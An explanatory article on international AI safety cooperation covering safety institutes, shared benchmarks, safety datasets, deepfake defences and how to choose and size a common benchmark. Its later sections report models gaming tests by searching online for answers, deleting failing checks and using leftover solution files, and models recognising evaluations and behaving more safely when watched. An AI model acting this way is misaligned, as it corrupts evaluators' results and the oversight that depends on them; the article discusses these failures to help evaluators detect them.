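# Shared benchmarks, datasets and deepfake defences in international AI safety cooperation

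## What countries can share and who is sharing it

International cooperation on AI safety is joint or coordinated work by governments, companies and researchers in different countries to find and reduce the harms of AI systems. Some of it is diplomacy, such as summits, declarations and voluntary commitments. The rest is technical work on things engineers can build once and use in many places, such as tests for AI models, datasets of their failures, and tools that recognise faked images and voices. States do much of their shared technical work through safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. Britain and the United States launched the first two in November 2023. The institutes' common forum is the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

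No institute has the staff to build all of these things alone, and joint work takes staff time too, so each must choose what to build with others, what to build itself, and what to take ready-made from someone else. The Network's members left the wider question of priorities open when they met in December 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists it among the unsettled questions and notes that evaluators have limited money, people and time. The French institute, INESIA, has since proposed a starting point, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. INESIA suggests that evaluators first name the decision the work will inform, and for whom, and ask which results would change the next step. They should then begin with light tests, which quickly show whether there is anything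 to examine in depth. This advice is for evaluators in general, but it also applies to shared work, because a joint test whose results would change nobody's decision takes up every partner's time without helping any of them.

The most obvious reason for countries to share is to save effort. Testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser, has become expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, estimates that one recent exercise cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by 9 models across 9 benchmarks. If ten institutes each repeated it, they would spend about $400,000 and learn little beyond whether the first result held up. Institutes that work separately also tend to produce results that can't be compared, because small differences in method change the scores. Sharing also helps institutes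 test in more languages. UK AISI noted that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system, and few institutes employ people who can judge a model's answers in Swahili, Korean and French. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, single out multilingual testing as work for which global cooperation could be especially useful. Finally, some harms cross borders whatever one country does at home. For example, a fraudster in one country can clone a voice to deceive a family in another.

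### Benchmarks, safety datasets and countermeasures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. GAIA, for example, is a set of questions that an AI assistant answers using web search and other tools. Each question has a short correct answer, and the score is the share that the assistant gets right. A single run on a leading model can cost $2,829.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Raji and colleagues, adds a social condition to this definition. It describes a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a community of researchers has "picked up" as a shared framework for comparing methods. By that standard, a test that only its maker runs is not yet a benchmark, even if its questions are good. The metric counts success or failure for each output, then condenses those counts into a single number for the whole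 set. A later review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), extends this definition to include tests in which a person interacts with the system.

Shared benchmarks predate chatbots. In the mid-1980s the speech-recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek was promoting what he called the Common Task Framework, and shared evaluation campaigns for information retrieval and machine translation followed. Governments now want to use such scores to judge safety, which is new.

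Partners should agree on vocabulary early, because the same words have different meanings in different documents. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed the guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) in July 2026. It uses "evaluation" to mean one set of tasks and "testing run" to mean the whole exercise. According to a footnote in the guidance, many others call the set of tasks a benchmark and the whole exercise an evaluation. Two institutes that agree to "share evaluations" may therefore mean different things.

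A safety dataset is a collection of prompts, answers, labels, incident records or media files that people use to test or improve the safety of AI systems. One example is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. It shows what goes wrong in practice, and so what is worth testing, but it has no rule for scoring systems. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that never reach the press. Cooperation could help to fill this gap, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries begin by agreeing on what counts as an "AI incident", since national monitoring systems with a common definition could exchange records.

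A countermeasure is a technical defence against misuse. The countermeasures most relevant here mark, detect or block synthetic media, which is images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely depicts a real person or event. One example of a countermeasure is the C2PA specification, a technical standard for provenance records. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a media file, that shows where the file came from and how it was edited. Software can check the signature and show the file's history to a viewer. An institute can learn something from a benchmark that no one else runs, but this kind of countermeasure depends on others adopting it. A provenance record is of little use if the website that receives the file discards it.

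How the three kinds of item fit together affects what partners should agree on first. A benchmark is a dataset plus a scoring rule, so partners who share only the data do not share a benchmark and may report different results for the same model. Suppose two institutes put the same 200 dangerous requests to the same model. It refuses 150, complies with 20, and refuses the other 30 but still gives away part of the answer. An institute that counts those 30 as refusals will report a refusal rate of 90 per cent, while one that counts them as failures will report 75 per cent.

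The Network's guidance therefore recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits a model poorly shows little about its capabilities.

Developers of deepfake detectors need both a dataset and a benchmark. They train a detector on a large collection of files labelled genuine or fake, then test it on files that were not in the training data, using a rule for scoring its mistakes. The rule matters because a detector can pass a fake as genuine or flag a genuine recording as fake, and a court or newsroom may consider one mistake far worse than the other. Countries that exchanged detectors without a common test set would have no good way to tell which one to use.

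### Coordination and collaboration

Countries can share any of these items loosely or closely. Bucknall and colleagues define "coordination" as acknowledging shared views or agreeing to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and "collaboration" as pursuing shared goals jointly. They use "cooperation" for both. They concede that scholars do not agree on these terms, but this reference uses the distinction because it is practical.

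The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 is an example of coordination. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, but undertook no joint work to act on it. An example of collaboration is a joint safety test by the American and British institutes, whose staff worked on the same model, OpenAI's o1, before its release.

Countries would coordinate on incident records by keeping separate databases that use the agreed definition, and collaborate by running one database with a common staff. Institutes coordinate on a benchmark when each runs the same public test and scores it the same way, and they collaborate when they write the questions together. Governments might coordinate on synthetic media by each asking companies to adopt the same marking standard, or collaborate by funding one team to build a detector.

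Coordination is easier to start because nobody has to open their systems to anyone else, but its value depends on whether each party does what it said it would. Collaboration lets partners see each other's work directly but requires more of them, and how much more depends on the task. Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk that a partner will act harmfully when countries jointly develop benchmarks or other test datasets. Joint testing may be riskier, because partners may need privileged access to the evaluation systems and to the model itself.

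One country can also build a tool and let the rest use it, which is cheaper than either of the other options. Britain's institute made Inspect, a software package for running tests on AI models, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation made a comparable one called Moonshot. The Network used both in its first joint test, although, as Bucknall and colleagues observe, neither was a product of international cooperation. Both include many public benchmarks. For an institute with a handful of engineers, adopting one of these tools is probably a better first step than negotiating a joint project, and it makes a later joint project easier because the partners will be running the same code.

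### The Network

The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, which a group of governments issued at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. It formed six months later in San Francisco. Ten members signed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) on 21 November: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. The United States was the first chair. By July 2026 the Network had taken its present name and the British institute had become its coordinator, but the ten members were the same.

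Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement but did not become members of the international network of AI safety institutes. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes both as potential members until September 2024, when the United States confirmed that Kenya would be the last to join at that stage. The two are represented only through the European Union's seat. Kenya is the only African member, and Latin America has none, which limits the help the Network can give with languages its members lack.

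The members set themselves four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The wording is cautious. Members "plan to" do this work, and the description of each area includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". They may share the results of their national tests but are not obliged to.

The agenda in San Francisco was narrower. NIST, the American standards agency that the US institute belonged to, published a fact sheet on the launch (2024) that lists three topics on which the hosts thought international coordination was most urgent.

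- **Synthetic content.** The members published a joint research agenda on how secure and robust the existing methods of marking and tracing AI-generated media are, on new methods, and on safeguards that stop models from producing harmful media in the first place. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to this research. The largest single pledge came from South Korea, at $1.8 million a year for four years.
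- **Testing of foundation models,** the large general-purpose models on which many products rest. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model makes things up although the text it should rely on is in front of it.
- **Risk assessment of advanced AI.** The members agreed on six qualities that an assessment should have: it should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

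Early progress on the three kinds of shared item was uneven. Countermeasures had a funded research agenda, and benchmarks had a pilot under way. Safety datasets had no programme of their own, although countermeasures and benchmarks both depend on them. The agreement on risk assessment was coordination in the strict sense, since it listed qualities for each member to pursue at home and produced no tool.

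China is not a member of the Network. It signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, but not the Seoul Statement, and its only participants in the San Francisco meetings were individual experts, who attended some of them. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) considers possible explanations, including slow bureaucracy in Beijing and the organisers' wish to work with "like-minded" partners, but finds the reason unclear. One obstacle was that China had no safety institute to send. In February 2025 it presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a consortium of eight existing research bodies that describes its role as representing China in dialogue with such institutes abroad.

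Chinese and Western specialists work together elsewhere. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American papers in the field have no foreign author. The Chinese and American governments have worked together much less. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This bilateral channel is separate from the Network and its tests.

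Governments outside the Network have also begun to promise shared tools. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries and the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could encompass" benchmarking tools, adversarial testing protocols and stress test results. They also recognised the Network's role in making methods and results easier to compare. The signatories include only four of the Network's ten members, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Because the United States did not sign the declaration, three of the largest American AI developers have promised to help build a public repository that their own government has not endorsed.

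## How to judge which shared item brings the widest benefit

Governments that promise to fill a public repository have to decide what to build for it. An item is a good candidate for joint work if it helps many people, would be much worse if each country built its own, and reveals little sensitive information when partners share it. Economists have ways to estimate the benefit, and Bucknall and colleagues have analysed the risk in some detail. An institute needs to assess both, because an item that is safe to share may not be useful to anyone.

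### Public, club, common and private goods

Economists sort goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep others out. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to international affairs in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. An oil reserve that straddles a border is a private good, because each barrel goes to one buyer and the owners control the wells. Fish in the ocean are a common good, because nobody can keep other boats away and every catch leaves fewer fish for them. A satellite network is a club good, because its operator can refuse outsiders but an extra user takes nothing from existing ones. A stable climate is a public good, because every country benefits from it without using it up and no country can exclude another.

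AI safety work includes all four types of goods. An engineer's working hours are a private good, and a secret test that a few institutes share is a club good. A published standard for marking AI images is a public good, because one company can adopt it without leaving less for others.

A published benchmark starts out as a public good but can lose its value for everyone through contamination. This happens when its questions end up in companies' training data, so that scores rise although the models have not improved. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 experts, recommends keeping test materials secure and maintaining them over time. Anyone comparing a benchmark with a marking standard should therefore count the benefit over the benchmark's useful life, which may be short.

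Markets tend to supply too few public goods. A company that pays for safety work bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing. Joint public work therefore adds the most where nobody could sell the result. A company can charge banks for a deepfake detector, so some detectors will exist whatever governments do. Few companies have a similar commercial reason to collect and label chatbot failures in Amharic.

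Sometimes one country gains so much from a public good that it pays for all of it. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call actors in this position a "privileged group". Britain, which built the Inspect software alone, looks like an example. Pooling money does not guarantee speed either. ITER, a fusion project that several rival powers fund together, is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private start-ups are on course to overtake it.

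Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish the good, which is safe AI, from the tools that help produce it. A benchmark improves safety only when a developer fixes the problems it reveals or a regulator acts on the results.

### How contributions combine

The value of joint work also depends on how the partners' contributions combine, and Blomquist and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. In an aggregate effort, every contribution adds to a total. Their example is the regulation of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. It required both the countries that made CFCs and those that used them to take part. In a weakest-link effort, the poorest performer sets the result for everyone, as when a disease spreads from the one country that is not watching for it. In a single-best-shot effort, only the best attempt counts, because everyone can use it once it exists. An example would be a new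 method for proving that software meets its safety requirements.

Suppose countries A, B and C put 9, 5 and 1 units of work into a shared project. The result is 15 if the contributions are added together, 1 if the smallest contribution sets the result, and 9 if only the largest counts. The partners then fund two more units of work and give both to one country.

| Who gets the two extra units | Total effort | Weakest link | Single best effort |
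|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 1 | 9 |
| Country A (9 units so far) | 17 | 1 | 11 |
| Country B (5 units so far) | 17 | 1 | 9 |
| Country C (1 unit so far) | 17 | 3 | 9 |

If contributions add up, the partners can give the money to whoever works most cheaply. If the result depends on the weakest link, only help for C changes anything, and A could double its own work without effect. If it depends on the best attempt, the partners should back A and make sure that B and C can use what it produces. Splitting the money equally as a compromise would raise the weakest link only to about 1.7 and the best attempt only to about 9.7.

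The benefit of a shared benchmark depends mostly on the best attempt, because one careful test that everyone can run is more useful than ten mediocre ones. Language coverage depends on aggregate effort, because a test in Korean doesn't help speakers of Swahili and each country has to supply what it knows. Blomquist and colleagues classify common standards for safety assessment as aggregate effort for a different reason, which is that developers may move their work to places with laxer rules if only some countries apply the standards.

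Safety datasets come closest to being worth the sum of what each country contributes. An incident record from Brazil adds to one from Japan if both countries use the same definitions and the records describe different events. Careless labelling by one contributor can still make part of the dataset unreliable, so partners need to check each other's work.

Media defences depend on different contributors when they are built and when they are adopted. Designing a detector depends most on the strongest team, but that team needs recordings from many countries to train it. Adoption depends more on the platforms that do the least. Provenance records are lost if one website discards them, and an abusive image that most sites block stays available on the one that does not. Partners planning a shared defence might therefore fund one strong team to build it, ask every country for data, and spend the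 rest on helping the least equipped platforms adopt it.

### What sharing can give away

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of geopolitical rivals working together on technical AI safety, with the United States and China as their main case. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more useful. Joint work might also help a rival more than oneself, through either the results or access to skilled people and equipment. It might expose secrets, because a study of how much damage AI-driven hacking could do to a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. Finally, it might give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

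The table applies these risks to four areas of work, based on the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues.

| Area | What it covers | What could go wrong | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training took | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security; a partner may plant a flaw that lets it cheat later | Checking only agreed facts; developing the tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws |
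| Protocols | Written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident | States or companies may bend a standard to suit themselves | Keeping to knowledge that all parties already have |
| Infrastructure | Computers and software for safety research | Partners may use shared computers to build harmful systems, or tamper with shared code | Controlling how partners use the computers; starting with general test software, which reveals little |
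| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves | Test methods may help a rival; dangerous topics may expose secrets; joint tests may need access to models | Choosing less sensitive topics, such as false or biased answers |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" argues that rivals can share verification and protocols more easily than infrastructure and evaluations, though it does not advise countries to avoid the harder areas. Verification mostly confirms what a developer already knows about its own system, so it seldom makes the system better. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty lets members fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols consist of existing knowledge written down, so nobody has to reveal anything new.

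Evaluations are harder to judge because measuring a model's abilities can help someone increase them. To find out the most a model can do, testers use elicitation, meaning prompts and settings that bring out its best performance. One such prompt, "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A numerical score for a dangerous skill could also guide someone trying to build a system with that skill. Song and colleagues warn that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

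Most of these problems do not arise when countries jointly write a benchmark on a harmless subject. The people writing the questions need no access to anyone's model, and they can leave elicitation to whoever runs the test. For this reason, Bucknall and colleagues see little chance of a partner doing harm through jointly built benchmarks, even though they rate evaluations as a difficult area. The other risks depend on the subject. Questions about biased answers reveal little, while questions about attacking a power grid might reveal a good deal, even though technical methods exist for keeping test data private.

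Bucknall and colleagues class the marking of AI-generated media as verification, which puts watermarks and provenance records among the easier things to share. They do not examine the risks of marking separately, and their reasoning does not carry over to detectors, because a forger can test fakes against a published detector until one goes undetected.

The analysis by Bucknall and colleagues concerns rivals, so the dangers of sabotage and of helping the other side are probably smaller among the Network's members. It ranks what is safer to share and does not set out to study benefits, so a harmless but useless protocol would rank well. A high enough benefit can justify sharing even in a very sensitive field. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the designs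 were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

### Where published priorities agree

Several groups have published lists of what countries should cooperate on. Song and colleagues look for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. Their first example is risk thresholds, the test results at which a developer or government should act. Another is a warning to other countries that a new system could help criminals around the world.

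*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) changed the definition of an area of mutual interest to one in which collaboration carries minimal downside risk. This is a weaker condition, because partners can safely share something that neither wants. The list has broad support. Its contributors come from 13 countries and include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

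The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from a programme with leaders at two Beijing institutions and the University of Cambridge. It proposes five tasks for countries to coordinate:

- safety evaluations
- checks on whether companies keep their safety commitments
- incident reporting and response
- the governance of AI agents and of models that anyone can download
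- help for countries with fewer resources

Both lists support shared benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues count multilingual safety benchmarks among the field's persistent challenges. The World Internet Conference includes jointly developed benchmarks and datasets under its first task. It recommends that countries start by exchanging methods and testing together, and then gradually move towards accepting each other's results.

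The case for sharing incident records is at least as strong. Bengio and colleagues name shared incident reporting as a priority in every policy area they cover, from cyberattacks to mental health. Few countries are ready for it, according to the World Internet Conference, whose researchers assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators. They graded each from S (the highest) to D and treated the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements". Only about a quarter of the countries had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30 per cent had them for exchanging risk information across borders and holding joint exercises. More than half, however, had them for taking part in international bodies and standards work.

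These figures are rough. The researchers counted only public evidence available by 31 August 2026, so a country that reports incidents confidentially may look unprepared. They chose the countries partly because information about them was available, and only three of the 24 are lower-middle or low-income. The gap between attending meetings and exchanging records is still wide enough to take seriously, and a common reporting form would be an easy place to start. The World Internet Conference suggests fields for what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of the harm.

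For synthetic media, the priority has moved from research towards adoption. According to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*, the 2025 Singapore list recommended measures such as watermarks and the tracking of models, which could help investigators trace deepfakes. A year later, Bengio and colleagues described the science of preventing image-based abuse as comparatively mature, and saw standardisation and adoption as the main barrier for detection tools, watermarks and provenance data. People who download a model can often strip out its safeguards, which remains a serious research problem. The World Internet Conference also wants more concrete arrangements for certifying where media comes from, and points out that deepfake fraud spreads across systems too widely for one company or region to follow. If these assessments are right, the next few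 million dollars would do more good by getting platforms to use existing watermarks than by paying for new ones, although the money pledged at the Network's launch was for research.

The agreement between these lists is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same people helped write several of them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, worked on both Singapore lists and on the analysis by Bucknall and colleagues. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge contributed to the 2025 Singapore list, co-wrote the paper by Blomquist and colleagues, and co-led the World Internet Conference programme. None of the lists includes an estimate of what a shared item would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

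*Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, comes closer to doing so. Experts rated each research area for importance and for tractability, which is how readily work on it can make progress. The study multiplied the two ratings to get the area's "promise". An area rated 5 and 2 would score 10 and rank below one rated 3 and 4, which would score 12. The ratings assume $10 million of funding, and the study acknowledges that its method disadvantages research that is unlikely to produce usable results within two years. An institute could use the same method for shared items if it added a third rating for how much international cooperation would improve the result. Without that rating, a detector that one company could build alone might rank first.

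### Objections to the public-good view

Some critics worry that calling AI safety a global public good dilutes responsibility, because the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may do less if safety becomes everyone's job. Blomquist and colleagues take this seriously and suggest building up from national rules, with clear duties at each level. Nuclear safety developed this way, as improvements in the United States after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident later contributed to international standards. The reply is convincing for benchmarks, since a government can require its own developers to pass a test that other countries helped to write, but less so for deepfakes, which often reach a country through companies that its government does not regulate.

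Countries also have unequal power, and poorer ones may fear that safety requirements written elsewhere will delay their access to AI. Critics of climate policy have raised a similar concern, arguing that neutral-sounding agreements can impose the same duties on countries that contributed very different amounts to the problem. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that developing countries can accept the argument that safe AI could make every economy so much richer that distribution matters less, because countries without a voice now may miss both the early gains and the later decisions. They recommend training and knowledge transfer instead. For a shared benchmark or dataset, that means paying local experts to write and maintain part of it. The World Internet Conference similarly proposes low-cost tools in local languages.

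The hardest objection is that some safety work also makes AI more capable. Better methods for seeing inside a model can improve oversight but can also help engineers build riskier systems. Companies may also describe ordinary improvements as safety work to win public support, which is known as "safety-washing". Blomquist and colleagues reply that countries can begin with work that is easy to separate from capability, such as testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content, and incident-handling procedures. Most of the benchmarks, datasets and media defences that institutes might share belong to this group, with exceptions such as tests that themselves require advanced AI reasoning. For sensitive results, Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or partial disclosure.

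Even harmless projects depend on partners keeping their commitments. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found broad agreement in papers on AI races that competition weakens safety precautions. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can make cooperation between developers and states credible and enforceable. Shared tools require less trust than a treaty because each partner can inspect the code or data before using it. Blomquist and colleagues also see a role for countries that have advanced AI but no part in the main rivalries. Singapore comes close to fitting this description, having hosted both meetings where Chinese and American researchers discussed the priority lists.

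### A checklist for choosing

Suppose a partner proposes a shared set of Swahili requests to test whether chatbots will help write scam messages. Five questions should be enough to decide whether to join.

1. Who gains? Swahili speakers in several countries would, and so would any developer with customers there. If only one government would use the results, it should pay for the work itself.
2. What would exist anyway? A company, university or other institute may already have a similar test. If it does, the partners could spend their money on checking and extending it. They should also ask whether one of them would build the test alone.
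3. Will others adopt it? Before anyone writes a question, the partners should find at least two institutes or developers that will commit to running the test. It also helps to know which decision each of them would base on the result.
4. What does sharing reveal? The partners should go through the four risks one by one. The requests themselves probably give little away, but the chatbots' successful answers could serve as ready-made scam messages, so the partners might keep those private.
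5. Who maintains it? Scammers change their methods, and an old test will soon miss the new ones. One named body needs the staff and money to update the set, and the partners should agree in advance when to retire it. The World Internet Conference proposes judging help for poorer countries by whether people actually use, maintain and update the tools, which is a sensible measure for any shared item.

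## Choosing a benchmark for common use

Partners who want a common benchmark can adopt an existing one or write their own. Two public documents describe how to choose. The first, NIST AI 800-2, is a draft on automated benchmarks for language models. It covers defining objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 notice in which NIST opened the draft for comment. The second, the Network's guidance of July 2026, builds on NIST's draft and adds advice for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for governments and businesses.

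The guidance covers only existing tests in which software, often a second language model, grades the answers. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists what the Network left out, including how to build a new test, how to interpret results and how to test AI agents. The guidance also omits human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves what people can do. NIST has since drafted separate advice on these studies, which it opened for comment in November with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

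### From a purpose to a shortlist

The Network advises evaluators to first write down why they are testing, then define the measurement construct (the specific ability or behaviour they want to measure) and state what it excludes. For the Swahili scam requests, the partners would have to choose between measuring how well a chatbot can write a scam message and how readily it agrees to write one, because a chatbot's skill can't be measured if it refuses every request.

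That skill also has parts, since a convincing message needs both fluent Swahili and a plausible story, for example about a blocked mobile-money account. The Network recommends measuring such parts separately. Otherwise a low score could mean only that the chatbot's Swahili is poor, in which case the developer's next language update would raise the score.

The next step is to survey existing benchmarks, starting with the public ones in Inspect and Moonshot. For each candidate, evaluators record what its makers say it measures, read some of the questions, and check whether leading models already score near the top. They also judge its construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is said to measure. For instance, a model could know every term in a quiz on phishing and still write unconvincing scam messages. Evaluators who use an indirect test like this need other evidence that its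 scores are linked to the ability to write scam messages, such as the judgement of fraud investigators.

A test is useless for comparing models if they all fail it or all pass it, so difficulty matters. A human baseline helps show whether 10 per cent is a poor score or a remarkable one. Evaluators should also look for faulty questions. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 per cent through correct answers alone. Reading 100 randomly chosen questions from a test like this would take an institute about an afternoon and should turn up six or seven faulty ones, so it is worth doing before countries adopt the test.

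The remaining checks are for contamination and cost. Cost includes staff time and computing, and a benchmark with published results is cheaper to adopt because newcomers can check their set-up against known scores. Automated grading saves money, but the Network warns that it can distort the choice by favouring whatever a machine can score easily. Software can count refusals but may misjudge whether a message would deceive a pensioner in Mombasa. The remedy is to have people grade a representative sample as well and see how often they agree with the software.

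### What partners must keep the same

The Network requires that scoring always match but allows prompts to differ, so the right prompt depends on what the partners want to learn. Suppose model A does best when the prompt asks for a plan first, and model B does best without one. An institute that wants to measure each model's best performance should give each its best prompt. If it wants to know which model serves a bank's customers better, it should give both the prompt the bank would use.

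An evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports the highest score has partly measured luck. The Network therefore recommends splitting the items into three separate sets. Evaluators explore with two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the items, and keep the other 20 to 30 per cent for the score they report. Partners in different countries should probably also agree how much tuning each model gets, or the result will depend on how much time each partner's engineers had.

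Common scoring requires an agreed way to combine the results of repeated attempts. If a model solves any given task on half of its attempts and gets five attempts at each, its average score is 50 per cent. It scores about 97 per cent if one success in five is enough, and about 3 per cent if all five must succeed. The 97 per cent score is the most relevant to an institute worried about criminals, who can try again after a failure, while a hospital that needs the right answer every time should use the 3 per cent score.

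Partners also need to record which company runs the model. Some providers compress models to save computing power, and some limit how much text a model accepts, so two institutes may test different versions under the same name. The Network suggests comparing results from a small first run with published scores and investigating any large difference before paying for the full test.

### How many questions are enough

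A benchmark with too few questions can't separate systems that really differ. Suppose one system would get 80 per cent of all possible questions of this kind right and another 85 per cent. The usual standard is a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference between equal systems and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If each system answers its own random set of questions, the number each needs is

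(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900.

The first bracket comes from the two error rates, and the second is the combined variance of one right-or-wrong answer from each system. The last figure is the gap between the systems' scores. Because the gap is squared, larger differences take far fewer questions to detect, and telling 80 from 90 per cent takes about 200 questions per system.

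Giving both systems the same questions also reduces the number needed, because evaluators can compare the systems question by question, and an unusually hard question no longer counts against only one of them. If only the better system is right on 10 per cent of the questions, only the weaker one is right on 5 per cent, and both succeed or both fail on the rest, the variance falls from 0.2875 to 0.1475 and about 460 shared questions are enough. Fewer questions are needed the more often the two systems succeed and fail on the same ones.

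The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Ten rewordings of one question add little more information than one version, and repeated attempts reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers without covering new subject matter. NIST AI 800-3 describes a method that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates the sources of variation. NIST tested the method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

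Partners who also use a benchmark to tune prompts have fewer items left for the final score. If they keep only 20 to 30 per cent of a 1,000-item benchmark for that score, they have 200 to 300 items, which is enough to tell a score of 80 per cent from one of 90 per cent but usually not from one of 85 per cent. The Network calls its percentages for this split a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more, so partners with a large benchmark can tune on a few hundred items and keep the rest for the final score.

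### How a common benchmark stops working

The best-known failure is saturation, when the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. MMLU lasted longer. According to Understanding AI, the best score was 43.9 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023. GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2 per cent in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores.

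FrontierMath's hardest tier remained useful for 14 months. The Network published its guidance 20 months after its launch, so a benchmark negotiated at that pace could be out of date before anyone ran it.

A saturated safety test is still useful. If every leading chatbot refuses 99 per cent of a set of dangerous requests, partners can't use the set to rank them, but they can use it to spot a new release that refuses only 90 per cent. They can keep it as a minimum check that takes little effort to run, and use harder requests to compare chatbots.

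Contamination is harder to spot because it raises scores, as real improvement does. It can happen even if a developer never copies the questions. The Network notes that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores, and a company has a strong reason to do this if its customers compare models on a public test. Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If a model answers 88 per cent of the published questions correctly but only 76 per cent of the new ones, practice or memory probably explains most of the gap.

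Partners can lower the risk by keeping questions or answers private. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Models can still cheat during the test. They have searched for answers online, deleted checks that their code was failing and found solution files left on the test computer. The Network recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and scanning transcripts for cheating.

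The failure that matters most for safety is a model recognising that it is being tested. If a prompt contains clues that it is a test, the model may refuse a dangerous request that it would comply with from a real user. Evaluators can look for transcripts in which the model mentions being tested, and the Network asks them to report these alongside the score. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, and measuring this is still an open research problem. A famous benchmark may be especially easy to recognise, since its questions and discussions of them appear in training data. New questions in the same format might not help much, so partners should also vary the setting, for instance by basing some requests on messages from real users.

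### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

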